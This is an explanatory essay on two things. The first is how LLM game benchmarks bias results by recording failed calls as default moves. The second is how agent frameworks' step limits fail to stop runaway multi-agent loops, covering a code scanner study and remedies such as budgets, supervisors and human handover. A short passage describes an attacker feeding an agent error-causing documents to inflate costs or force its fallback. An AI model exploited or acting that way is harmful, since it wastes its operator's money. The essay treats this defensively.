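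Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Their models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the valve buyers' payoffs, and the harness records DEFECT after one failed retry. A follow-up study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), uses the same rule.

If a share f of calls fail and agents cooperate at rate p in the rest, then

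reported cooperation = (1 − f)p + fd,

where d is 1 for a cooperative default and 0 for a defecting one. Suppose agents truly cooperate 60% of the time and 5% of calls fail. A cooperative default gives 62%, and a defecting default gives 57%. The difference between the two always equals the failure rate, so two laboratories testing the same model could disagree by five points because of a line of error-handling code.

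The formula also helps identify findings that defaults are unlikely to explain. Ye and colleagues found that rewriting the same description of a player in a different format, such as a table instead of prose, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. Defaults alone could produce that gap in one-off decisions only if at least 76% of the replies in one format failed, which is hard to believe of GPT-5.2. The same change shifted another model's cooperation rate by only 1 point, which a few unreadable replies could explain.

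Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues saw no parsing failures in Llama 4, the model in their main experiments, so the GREEN default probably had little effect there. It could still have affected the eight other models in their initial comparison. They found that formatting errors were most common in the first round. Cooperation among people in the original experiment started high and then declined, so a model that often failed at the start would have matched the human pattern partly because of the default.

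### How one failed call spreads

In a repeated game, the other player responds to the default move. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, but A's call fails in round 1 and the harness records a defection.

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect (default) | Cooperate | 5, 0 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 |

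The alternation continues until the game ends or another call fails. Each player averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3, and cooperates in half the rounds instead of all of them. If a second call fails for the player who was about to cooperate, both players defect in that round and every later one, and each gets 1 point per round.

With a 5% failure rate, the chance that a player cooperates in round k is 0.95ᵏ, because every cooperative move after the first round copies an earlier one, and each copy has a 5% chance of failing. By round 10, cooperation has fallen to 60%. The average over the ten rounds is 76%, although neither player chose to defect first. In ten unconnected one-round games, the same failure rate would have left cooperation at 95%.

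With a cooperative default, these two players would always appear to cooperate, however often their calls failed. Against a player who always defects, the same default would give the opponent 5 points for each failed call.

Real models don't follow tit for tat so exactly. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) matched the play of five models to four textbook strategies, and about 95% of the tit-for-tat labels were only approximate fits. After a default move, a more forgiving model would soon cooperate again, while a less forgiving one might never do so.

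The players also have little chance of spotting a default. In the GREEN study, each prompt lists the neighbours' last choices and earnings without marking any choice as automatic. The instructions do include a rule, carried over from the experiment with people, that the system will choose for anyone who takes longer than 20 seconds. An agent that infers its opponent's depth of reasoning from past moves, as in Zhang and Sarkar's games, would treat a default as evidence of that depth.

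Agents in CATArena learn from defaults in another way, because they study the logs and results of the whole tournament before rewriting their programs. One agent searched the poker results for the number of wins, then read the code of the top performers. If some of those wins came against programs that kept crashing, the agent may have copied a strategy that had faced little competition.

### A token limit recorded as defection

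The failure rates in these examples are fairly low, but a token limit that is too low can turn most of a model's moves into defaults. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found this in their own benchmark after publishing the first results. They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. When some models reached the limit and returned an empty answer, the software silently replaced it with a fixed action.

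In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the default move was to defect. This default accounted for 1,498 of the 1,920 moves recorded for the model Kimi K2, or 78%. Even if Kimi K2 had cooperated in every reply it completed, its cooperation rate would have been 22%. In a bluffing game, defaults made up 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 records and 1,101 of GPT-5 mini's 1,280. In a game where two players try to converge on the same word, 35.7% of the recorded moves were artefacts of cut-off replies.

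Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew their description of Kimi K2's behaviour. They also found that the remaining valid data couldn't support a correlation they had reported between different kinds of strategic skill. In the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated in about 89% of valid replies, compared with 76% in the original records. By the formula above, this implies that about 15% of the records were defaults.

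Even the 89% may be too low. Removing the default moves afterwards doesn't remove their effects on the other players, and some of the valid defections may have been retaliation for those defaults.

### Playing badly and failing to answer

*LLM CHESS* (2025) reports unfinished games separately from wins. DeepSeek R1 won 32.3% of its games against an opponent that moves at random, and only 62.4% of the games ended normally. When GPT-4.1 produced the final answer from suggestions by R1 and two copies of a smaller model, every game ended normally and the win rate rose to 62.9%. The other models may have improved the moves as well, but R1's original score probably understated its chess ability.

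Whether to separate default moves from chosen ones depends on the purpose of the score. A company choosing a purchasing agent may want a single figure, since an order that never arrives is no better than a bad one. A researcher studying whether a model cooperates needs to know which moves the model chose.

Separating them is not always easy, because failures aren't random. In Game Arena's chess games, the weakest models needed more than five retries per game and often more than ten. Only 10% to 20% of those retries came in the first half of the game, and models needed more retries against stronger opponents. Many retries followed illegal moves in complicated positions, such as leaving the king in check, so they partly reflected weak play. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which uses the board game Ludo, also found failures concentrated in certain positions. One model, Qwen-Plus, made illegal moves in 4%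 of positions overall but in 43% of those where the dice would carry a piece past the finish. A score based only on valid moves would leave out many of the positions that were hardest for the model.

The harness also affects the failure rate. When Chai and colleagues stopped showing models the current board and the legal moves, the share of trials that ended in a forfeit for invalid or missing moves rose from 2.7% to 27.6%. This restricted harness also used different instructions. In a further test on positions it had previously solved, GPT-5.5 won 39.7% of trials with the full harness and 9.5% with the restricted one. It still won 38.1% when the researchers kept the original instructions and removed only the board updates and the extra commands. The wording of the instructions and the feedback may therefore explain much of the models' apparent inability to remember the board.

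### The case for defaults, and what to disclose

Ye and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that it avoids dropping failed runs and keeps the set of actions fixed. Dropping failed runs can remove much of the data. If 5% of calls fail and researchers discard every ten-round game between two models that contains a failure, they keep only 36% of the games. One network in the GREEN study has 625 players, so even if only one call in 10,000 failed, 46% of ten-round runs would contain a failure. The remaining runs would also be unrepresentative, since they would come disproportionately from the models and situations in which calls fail least often.

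A default does little harm if it is rare. The random legal move in Alpha-Kitten replaced 21 of Gemma 4 31B's 135,319 decisions and none of Qwen3-30B's. Readers can know this only if researchers count defaults separately from errors. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, 29% of games contained at least one logged error. Retries fixed nearly all the errors, and the harness chose for an agent only 20 times in 3,800 rounds. All 20 involved one model whose provider was limiting the number of requests.

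An upper bound on defaults helps when exact counts aren't available. The payoff-scaling study also records an unreadable reply as a defection. It explains which way this biases the results and reports zero defaults for the one model whose retries could be counted. For the others, it gives only an upper bound of 2%. The smallest effect in the study was an 8-point change in Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate, so a default rate of at most 2% is unlikely to explain it on its own.

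Failures can also be more common in one version of an experiment than in another. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) covers 1,080 games of Werewolf and records how many were running at once. A heavier load can cause more timeouts, and the fallback moves may hurt one team more than the other, which a reader could easily mistake for a difference in strategy. The paper therefore analyses any version with a markedly different failure rate separately.

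A report should therefore state the limit, the number of retries and the default move, and count the defaults by model, experimental condition and round. It should also give their causes, because a default caused by an overloaded server is not evidence of a model's strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun went further and published a file that marks every recorded move as valid or not, so other researchers can redo the analysis.

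For one-off decisions, researchers can calculate the result under both defaults and report the range, such as 57% to 62% in the earlier example. For repeated games, they would have to rerun some games with the opposite default and see whether their conclusion changes. They can't just change the recorded moves afterwards, because the other player would have responded differently.

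## Deployed software: stopping rules, missing limits and a runaway loop

Researchers who write a benchmark choose its limits and defaults, but a company that builds an agent often takes both from a framework, a package of ready-made harness code. The company may then have a limit that nobody there chose, and whether it would stop a loop depends on what it counts.

### What the frameworks count

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, represents an agent's work as a graph of linked steps. Despite its name, the framework's "recursion limit" counts steps, not levels of nesting. When a graph reaches the limit, the caller gets an error, which LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes as a protection against infinite loops. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* says that a graph that reaches the limit often contains an infinite loop, and an older version of the page gives the simplest case, two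 steps that each always lead to the other. One of LangChain's reference pages gives the default limit as 25 and describes a setting that rejects anything lower, on the grounds that a lower limit would break valid runs.

The OpenAI Agents SDK limits the number of turns in a run. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, each tool call or handoff to another agent leads to another turn, and the run ends when the model gives a final answer. Reaching the turn limit causes an error, which a developer can replace with a fallback answer. Tessl's copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0 lists the default limit as ten turns.

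CrewAI, which organises agents into teams, instead requires each agent to give its best answer after a default limit of 20 iterations (CrewAI, *Agents*).

| Framework | What the limit counts | Default | What the caller gets at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Steps through the graph | 25 | An error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns in one run | 10 | An error, or an answer the developer wrote in advance |
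| CrewAI | One agent's iterations | 20 | The agent's best answer so far |

Microsoft's AutoGen, which is built around conversations between agents, lets developers end a conversation by capping the number of turns or by supplying a test that recognises a closing message. The test ends the conversation only if an agent eventually writes such a message.

These numbers are hard to compare because the units differ. TanStack, another toolkit, warns that a single turn under its *maxIterations* limit can contain many tool calls at once, so a purchasing agent limited to ten turns could place far more than ten orders. A company worried about duplicate orders needs a limit on orders, whether or not it also limits turns.

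A framework can also cap one loop and leave another open. CrewAI has an optional planning stage, in which an agent reflects on a task before starting it. If a developer switches planning on without setting a maximum number of attempts, the agent keeps planning until the model judges that it is ready, and no other rule stops it. CrewAI also sets no time limit by default. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read, CrewAI summarises it and continues, so the length of the conversation doesn't end the loop either. CrewAI does switch off delegation between agents by default, which removes one common cause of loops.

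### An error or a best guess

An error at least alerts the calling program to a failure, but it can discard finished work. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer describes agents that hit the turn limit while using tools. Some of the work seemed complete, but the developer couldn't retrieve the last tool result or any final output, and allowing one more attempt produced the same error.

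An error also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Suppose a purchasing agent orders the valves on its ninth turn and reaches the limit while writing the confirmation email. The calling program treats the run as failed and tries again, so the factory gets two deliveries. The harness should check whether an order already exists before applying any fallback.

A best guess keeps the partial work, but the caller may not realise that the agent was cut short. *Max Iterations*, from the documentation of an older LangChain toolkit, gives an example in which an agent keeps calling a tool named Jester and getting back a message about an invalid tool. With the default setting, the caller gets the fixed sentence "Agent stopped due to max iterations." With the alternative, the model makes one last attempt and answers, "Jester is the tool to use for this question." Nothing in the second answer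 shows that the agent hit a limit, so a program reading it would probably treat it as a normal result.

OpenAI's error handler lets the developer write a fallback message for the user and keep it out of the conversation history. If the message stayed in the history, the next model to read it might treat the message as something the agent chose to say, much as players in the benchmark games responded to default moves.

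### When no agent breaks its limit but the loop continues

Suppose the valve buyer has one agent that chooses suppliers and another that checks contracts, each with a limit of ten steps. The first picks a supplier in three steps and hands over the task. The second finds a problem in four steps and hands it back. If each handoff restarts the count, neither agent reaches its limit, and they can pass the task back and forth forever. Cutting both limits to five wouldn't stop this, but a single limit on their combined steps would.

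In the OpenAI SDK, the way a developer connects the agents determines whether one turn limit covers their whole exchange. A handoff inside a run continues the same loop, so the turns before and after it count towards the same limit. But when the user replies, the application starts another run with a new limit. If the "user" is a supplier's agent that answers every message, each answer gives the buyer's agent ten more turns.

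Per-agent turn limits can also multiply when agents start subagents. Suppose an agent can take ten turns and start one subagent in each, and its subagents can do the same. With three levels of agents, the total could reach 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 turns, although no agent takes more than ten. The total is unbounded unless the number of levels is also capped.

Bubble, a tool for building web applications, limits a similar problem with a depth count. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* explains that the count rises each time a workflow schedules itself or another workflow, and that Bubble terminates any workflow beyond the maximum depth. The count carries over when work passes to a different workflow, whereas the two purchasing agents had no count that carried over between them. But a depth limit controls only the length of a chain. If every workflow started two others, a depth limit of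 20 would still allow about a million workflows at the last level, so a system that can branch also needs a limit on total work.

A framework may not apply a limit everywhere, even when a developer sets it correctly. According to the documentation for PraisonAI, a smaller agent framework, its iteration limit previously didn't apply to some internal loops, which had fixed limits of 5, 10, 20 or 50. A developer who asked for at most three iterations could have got 50. The developer's setting now applies to every internal loop.

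### Searching 6,549 projects for uncovered loops

Hou and colleagues built a scanner to find this kind of gap before a program runs. Looking for the word "limit" in the code wouldn't be enough, because the limit might apply to the wrong loop. Looking for ordinary programming loops wouldn't be enough either, because a framework may create the repetition itself. For instance, a developer may register a tool in one file, and the framework may call it from somewhere else whenever the model asks. The scanner therefore works in five stages:

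1. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, handoffs, stored messages, exits and limits, including the connections that the framework makes.
2. It turns the description into a graph and finds every group of parts in which each part can lead back to itself.
3. It keeps the groups that an agent can actually enter and that can repeatedly spend money or add to stored data. It discards harmless repetition, such as reading a long list page by page.
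4. It identifies what makes each remaining loop continue, and checks whether a limit covers the whole repeating path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, filters out likely false alarms, and two researchers independently review what is left.

The projects were Python applications on GitHub, built with any of eight frameworks. Hou and colleagues left out tutorials, isolated examples and the frameworks themselves. The first four stages produced 340 candidates, the language model cut these to 74, and the reviewers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

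| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error, with no cap | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls, with no cap | 16 | 11 |
| Chat between agents, with no turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA had no limit on retries. If the model returned an empty reply, the program added the instruction "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and called the model again, so the conversation grew with every attempt. A counter that caps retries would fix this, but the code looks reasonable without one because a model nearly always produces some text on the second try.

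LangGraph accounted for 23 of the failures, although it has a default limit and the scanner is designed to accept a framework's default limit as sufficient. This can happen when a developer writes a loop inside a single step of the graph, because LangGraph counts one step however many times the loop calls the model. AutoGen accounted for another 22 failures and CrewAI for four. These totals don't show that CrewAI is safer, because they depend on how many of the projects used each framework.

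The 68 failures are a minimum for these projects, partly because the audit leaves out stalls that can be detected only from the meaning of the messages, such as two agents rephrasing the same proposal within a high turn limit. The team also found seven failures the scanner had missed by checking alerts from two simpler methods. The reviewers confirmed only failures that had passed the language model's filter. When Hou and colleagues reran the filter twice on the same candidates, it discarded four of the known failures the first time and eight the second, so it may have discarded real failures in the original run too.

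The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those scanned, but that share doesn't measure how often agents get stuck. A busy program with a rare loop may waste more money than an abandoned one with an obvious loop. The risk also depends on who can reach the agent. Hou and colleagues consider an attacker who can't change the code but can send documents or requests that keep causing errors. A supplier could do this to a buyer's agent to run up the buyer's costs or push the agent towards its fallback.

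Nearly half of the failures involved retries and tool calls, which can happen without a second agent. Even the 14 unlimited chats are conversation loops, which don't require nested predictions. The audit is therefore good evidence that developers leave out effective limits, but weak evidence about agents that get stuck by modelling each other.

### Repetition in failed runs, and in successful ones

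Cemri and Pan (2025) led a Berkeley team that used transcripts of agents at work to sort the failures of multi-agent systems into a taxonomy called MAST. Repeating a completed step made up 15.7% of the failures they labelled, and not recognising that a task was finished made up another 12.4%. Together, these failures to stop were more than four times as common as stopping too early, which made up 6.2%.

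These are shares of labelled failures, not of runs, so 15.7% is not the share of tasks in which agents repeated themselves. The models are also old by late 2026. The newest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and the others included GPT-4, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5.

Somewhat newer models still repeat steps, but repetition is a poor sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations and found that repeated steps were the most common failure for every model, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. Yet Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An investigator may have good reason to reread a log, for example after learning what to look for.

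It is also hard to find failures in these transcripts that clearly involve one agent misjudging another. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot study, tried to turn MAST's coordination failures into test questions about what a partner agent knows or is doing. The public data contains 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks. The pilot examined 217 from MetaGPT, along with transcripts from other frameworks, and produced 39 clean questions. This count doesn't measure how often agents misjudge each other, because a transcript can involve a misjudgement and still make a bad test question. But it is consistent with Hou and colleagues' finding that most loops had simpler causes.

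Most of these transcripts come from systems where the agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different parties and keep private information, and argues that MAST's repeated-step failure doesn't arise when each agent holds its own context. This may be true when an agent redoes a step because a shared record is confusing, but it can't be true of loops in general, since Ash and Flux got into one with only a channel between them and instructions to keep replying.

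### Eleven days and $47,000

The best-known account of a runaway loop between agents concerns GetOnStack, a company whose four agents researched market data. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), one agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and this continued for eleven days. The system had no cap on iterations and no live monitoring of costs, and the month's bill was $47,000.

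The story seems to come from a single Medium post by Teja Kusireddy, which the website Tech Startups picked up in November 2025, as Anhaia recounts in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*. Other versions, such as the first-person one that Data Party THU posted as *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, repeat the same events, so they don't add independent evidence. GetOnStack also has a commercial interest in the story, since it was developing a platform to provide the missing safeguards. ZenML describes the account as partly a product pitch.

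The weekly costs ZenML gives don't add up to the reported total either. They are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which sum to $25,658 and leave more than $21,000 unexplained. The loop may well have happened, since it is technically unsurprising, but the amount is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

Cost can rise quickly in such a loop because a model has to reread the conversation each time it replies. If every message is 500 tokens long and the harness resends the whole history, the models read about 2.5 million tokens over 100 messages and 250 million, a hundred times as many, over 1,000. Summaries and discounts for repeated text slow the increase in cost, and a maximum conversation length eventually stops it.

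A simple spending limit would have prevented most of the reported loss. The system cost about $18 a day in its first week. A daily limit of ten times that amount would have kept the cost of eleven days of looping to about $2,000, even if nobody had noticed. A limit on the number of messages between the two agents per request would have ended the loop sooner, perhaps within an hour.

Nothing in the account suggests that either agent was predicting the other. Each treated the other's question as a new request. A little more modelling might have helped, because an agent that realised its partner was waiting for the same answer could have assumed an answer and continued.

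### Choosing a limit that spares useful work

Every remedy stops some useful work along with the loops. LangChain acknowledges that complex graphs can reach the default limit without being stuck. If 2% of an agent's runs loop and 5% of the rest need more than 25 steps, a 25-step limit would stop all the loops, but about seven in ten of the runs it stopped would not have been looping.

A higher limit reduces that damage but makes each real loop more expensive. When a step costs a few cents, setting the limit well above normal use is usually better. When a step can place an order or send an email, a high limit on thinking and a low limit on actions would make more sense than a single limit for both.

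### Sharing one budget

The most direct remedy for a count that resets is a single budget for the whole task, including every handoff, retry and subagent. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks provide one by default, carry it through the whole loop and warn developers about any loop it doesn't cover. They also recommend limits on stored messages, since a growing history can fill the model's context before the turns run out.

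Agents that share a budget compete for it. If one agent spends 90% of it on a long search, the agent meant to check the contract may have too little left to finish. Reserving a share for each stage avoids this, but money set aside for one stage may go unused while another runs short. The harness also has to update the count reliably when several agents work at once, or two of them could each spend the last dollar.

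When two companies' agents negotiate, neither company can impose a budget on the other. The valve buyer can still cap its own side by counting messages about each order, and the count must carry over if the supplier's agent opens a new conversation. But as in the stalling example at the start, a supplier that learns the cap can hold out until the buyer's budget is nearly gone. The buyer can reduce this risk by keeping the exact cap private and using a fallback that doesn't favour the supplier.

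### Stopping when nothing changes

A harness can stop a run when the agent has made no progress, instead of counting steps. The simplest version compares each action with earlier ones and needs no further model calls. But stopping at the first repetition would have interrupted 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs. Requiring several identical actions in a row would interrupt fewer.

Comparing actions also misses loops in which the wording keeps changing, since two agents that ask each other for clarification can phrase every question differently. It is better to compare the state of the task: whether there is an order, whether any term of the offer has changed, and whether either agent has learned anything new. For the valve buyers, a harness could stop the talks after three exchanges that leave price, quantity and delivery date unchanged.

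This works less well when the agent should wait. An agent checking every hour for a supplier's reply will see no change until the reply arrives. It is also difficult to detect agents that keep making changes without making progress. In Anthropic's case of agents in conflict over a shared codebase, the agents changed the code constantly while undoing each other's work, so a detector would have had to store earlier states and compare new ones against them.

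### Asking another agent to judge

A supervising agent can recognise a loop from what the messages mean, which neither a counter nor a comparison of actions can do. It might see that two agents have been asking each other the same question in different words, or that an apparent repetition is a sensible second check. This requires more model calls, and a supervisor that rereads the whole conversation after every message would cost roughly as much to run as the agents it supervises. Checking after every tenth message removes most of that cost, but up to nine messages could be wasted before the supervisor detects a problem.

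Supervisors also make mistakes. The closest evidence comes from Hou and colleagues, who compared their scanner with a coding agent that read source code rather than live conversations. Across the 264 projects with candidate loops, the coding agent found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures and raised 90 other alerts, most of them wrong. It used about 34 times as many tokens per project as the scanner. In another test, GPT-5.4 mini filtered the scanner's candidates and kept only 41 of the 68 confirmed failures. Stronger models would presumably do better, but a company would be unwise to rely on a supervisor alone.

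A supervisor can become part of the loop, as the "CEO" agent in Anthropic's shop did. An evaluator that keeps sending work back for improvement causes the same problem. The harness should count the supervisor's turns too, and stop both agents at a fixed total even if the supervisor would continue.

### Handing over to a person

A person can resolve a dispute that the agents have no authority to settle, such as whether to accept a higher price. The OpenAI SDK can pause a run for human approval and resume it later from a saved state. Developers can therefore treat a limit as a checkpoint, so that a long but sound run can continue without starting again.

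People are slower and more expensive than another model call, and a team that gets dozens of false alarms a day may start approving them without looking. One of ZenML's proposed safeguards is an earlier and cheaper warning, an alert when spending reaches 80% of the daily budget. That gives someone a chance to look before the system shuts down, although in a fast loop the remaining 20% might last only minutes.

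The handover needs its own fallback, because nobody may answer. If the valve buyer's agent asks for help at six on a Friday evening and waits, the factory could run out of valves over the weekend. The agent could instead order the usual amount unless someone objects by a stated time. For an unusual purchase that the company couldn't cancel, it would be safer for the agent to let the request expire without ordering and alert a second person.
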